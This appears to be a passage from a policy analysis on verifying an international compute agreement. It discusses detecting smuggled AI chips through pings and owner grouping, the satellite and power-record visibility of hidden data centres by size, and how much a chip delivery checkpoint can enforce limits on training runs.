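Suppose an agency monitors 1 million exported chips. In a given week, 20,000 are silent for innocent reasons and 5,000 because they have been smuggled. Only one in five silent chips has been smuggled, so an inspector who checked silent chips at random would mostly find spares and chips still in unopened crates.

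Grouping the chips by owner would make smuggling much easier to detect. If 4,000 of the smuggled chips came from one buyer with 5,000, at least 80% of that buyer's chips would not answer pings, compared with about 2% elsewhere. At Megaspeed, the 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for were 37% of its imports. Pings would have exposed the gap within weeks, but new chips sitting in a warehouse would have looked the same as chips diverted to China.

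The Act would give companies a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism that fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and would then require them to report the failure. A treaty could go further and count every chip that does not respond as missing until inspectors had seen it. That puts the work of finding the chip on the owner, who knows where it should be. This approach fails when the owner has disappeared or is the government itself, because the verifier then has to search for the chips without knowing where to start.

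### Looking for a hidden data centre

Chips that do useful work need electricity and give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how visible that makes a facility at different sizes:

| Size | Power | Visible signs | If someone hides it deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Very large power supply and cooling plant | Difficult to hide, but inspectors can't rule it out |
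| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Very hard to find |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost nothing to find |

The drop between the second and third rows is largely due to cooling. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd from above. Cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a data centre that uses less power has the same kind of cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings.

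An experiment by Joshua Clymer supports this. His classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four data centres is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better than public researchers.

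Each more efficient generation of chips also makes the same amount of computing harder to detect from its power use. For example, about 4,400 B200s supply 10,000 H100e, and their servers would draw roughly 8 megawatts before cooling.

Electricity records give a second clue, because a data centre's demand hardly varies between day and night. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Getting the records also requires the electricity company's help, which a hostile government would not allow. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to enter the airspace, so only satellites work without any cooperation.

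Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They roughly estimate that, once investigators had traced as many owners as they could, perhaps a million chips at most would be left unaccounted for. That limit helps rule out only hidden clusters larger than a million chips.

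### How much of the work the checkpoint can do

Whether these gaps are tolerable depends on what an agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second does roughly 3 × 10²² operations in a year. To finish a forbidden run within a year, a cheat would need about 32 H100s under the strictest limit, 320 under a limit of 10²⁵ and 32,000 under the loosest. In real training, chips reach half that speed or less, so the cheat would need at least twice as many.

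Under the loosest limit, the cheat would need a facility that satellites could probably see unless they went to great lengths to hide it. The cheat could instead use 10,000 chips for six years or more, but the chips might not last that long and the model would be out of date. Under the two stricter limits, the cluster would not stand out among the air conditioners of an ordinary business district, so inspectors would have to rely on stopping chips from reaching it.

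A delivery checkpoint helps most with checking where chips are afterward. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Without a checkpoint, they would have to keep searching, because new chips could reach places they had already cleared. The benefit depends on tracking each chip from the checkpoint until it is installed, and the known smugglers have operated between those two points.

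The checkpoint can't shorten that first search by much. On Epoch AI's projections, a checkpoint that recorded every Nvidia chip from the start of 2027 would have covered about 148 million H100e by the end of 2028 (48 million from 2027 and 100 million from 2028), or roughly three-quarters of all that had ever been made. About 44 million H100e would predate the checkpoint, and a cheat would need less than 0.03% of them for a cluster of 10,000.

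A checkpoint could therefore be the main way to enforce a limit on the largest training runs, supported by pings and inspections to track the chips and satellites to look for large sites. It could contribute much less to enforcing a limit that a few hundred chips are enough to break.
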